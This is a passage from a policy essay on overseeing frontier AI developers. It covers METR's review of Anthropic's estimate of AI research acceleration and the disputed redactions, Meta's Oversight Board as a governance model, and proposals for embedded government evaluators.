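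The next disagreement was over the size of the acceleration, which Anthropic's August risk report put at less than a factor of two. On 5 November METR published a review of the report's section on automated research, along with a longer investigation based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

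Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a calculation from Anthropic's private numbers gave 1.97. That is less than two, so the August wording could be literally true while giving readers little idea of how close the company was to its limit. METR also had results from newer, unreleased models, so progress since August may explain some of the difference.

METR's finding is material under the decision test, even though its estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of two. The confidence interval includes figures on both sides of the threshold, so Anthropic could not safely plan on the assumption that it had not yet reached two.

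On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy's commitments apply in either case, so the filing settled the practical question. The wording let the company accept the consequence of METR's finding without agreeing that its models had already met the threshold in August. Rodriguez notes that the company has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

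Outsiders can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages METR gave it. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could disclose that there were redactions, how much access it had, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was warning about.

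That argument is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. The redactions distort the public debate because critics can attack only what they can see. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one unusually large training run may have caused a one-off jump in the scores, and that progress without it would be only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were the only part of the analysis Anthropic left unredacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

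Congress could subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Anthropic's directors don't need a subpoena. An internal unit could read the unredacted version for them, compare it with the August report, and find out why the earlier wording gave so little warning. It could also track whether the promised security measures were in place, since METR's assessment ended on 29 October.

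### Meta's Oversight Board

Embedded assessors can only publish their conclusions, but Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets an outside body, the Oversight Board, make some decisions for it. The Board reviews disputes about what people may post, and its orders to restore or remove a post are binding on Meta. It has issued more than 200 such decisions, according to Yoshino and Lemos (2026) in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. It has also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations on Meta's wider policies. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

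Yoshino and Lemos, both members, want AI developers to set up similar bodies with funding the company can't take back, fixed terms, and published reasons for every decision. They contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing agreement is not public and whose trustees serve one-year terms.

The Oversight Board can make decisions that bind Facebook, but it cannot compel the company to provide evidence. In 2021, when the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump, the company refused to answer seven of its 46 questions. Later that year, the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. An outside body with binding authority over AI releases would have the same weakness unless it could compel evidence.

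Restoring a post also costs Meta almost nothing, while holding back a model can cost an AI developer hundreds of millions of dollars. The Oversight Board can take up to 90 days to decide a normal case, and companies would resist giving such a slow body a veto over releases. They might accept binding decisions on narrower questions, such as whether a disputed passage in an assessor's report is sensitive enough to redact. An independent reviewer could read the passage in a secure room and decide within days. The company would still control its releases, but it would no longer decide alone which parts of the report the public can read.

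### Government evaluators inside companies

Members of Congress have proposed a route with more legal force. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Congress has not passed it.

A government evaluator would have two advantages over Apollo or METR. The company could not choose the evaluator or decline to renew its contract, and the evaluator could have a legal right to documents. The public might see no more than it does now, because regulators also keep trade secrets and security weaknesses confidential, but an official who could order a fix would have less need to make the findings public.

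One precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s. It limits how long each inspector can stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Inspectors for AI developers would be harder to recruit, because few people understand advanced models and the companies pay far more than the government does.

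Government employees can come under pressure too. Carmen Segarra was a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change that finding before they fired her in 2012. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding. Courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was true. If her account is true, taking a dispute to a regulator can recreate the problem the company's own auditors faced, because the regulator's managers can also press for a finding to be changed.

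Bank examiners routinely read internal audit reports and rely on them more when the audit department is good. Evaluators at an AI developer would probably do the same, since a handful of officials could not examine everything themselves. Management would find it harder to dismiss a finding that a regulator was likely to read, but the company's lawyers would have more reason to ask the auditors for softer wording.
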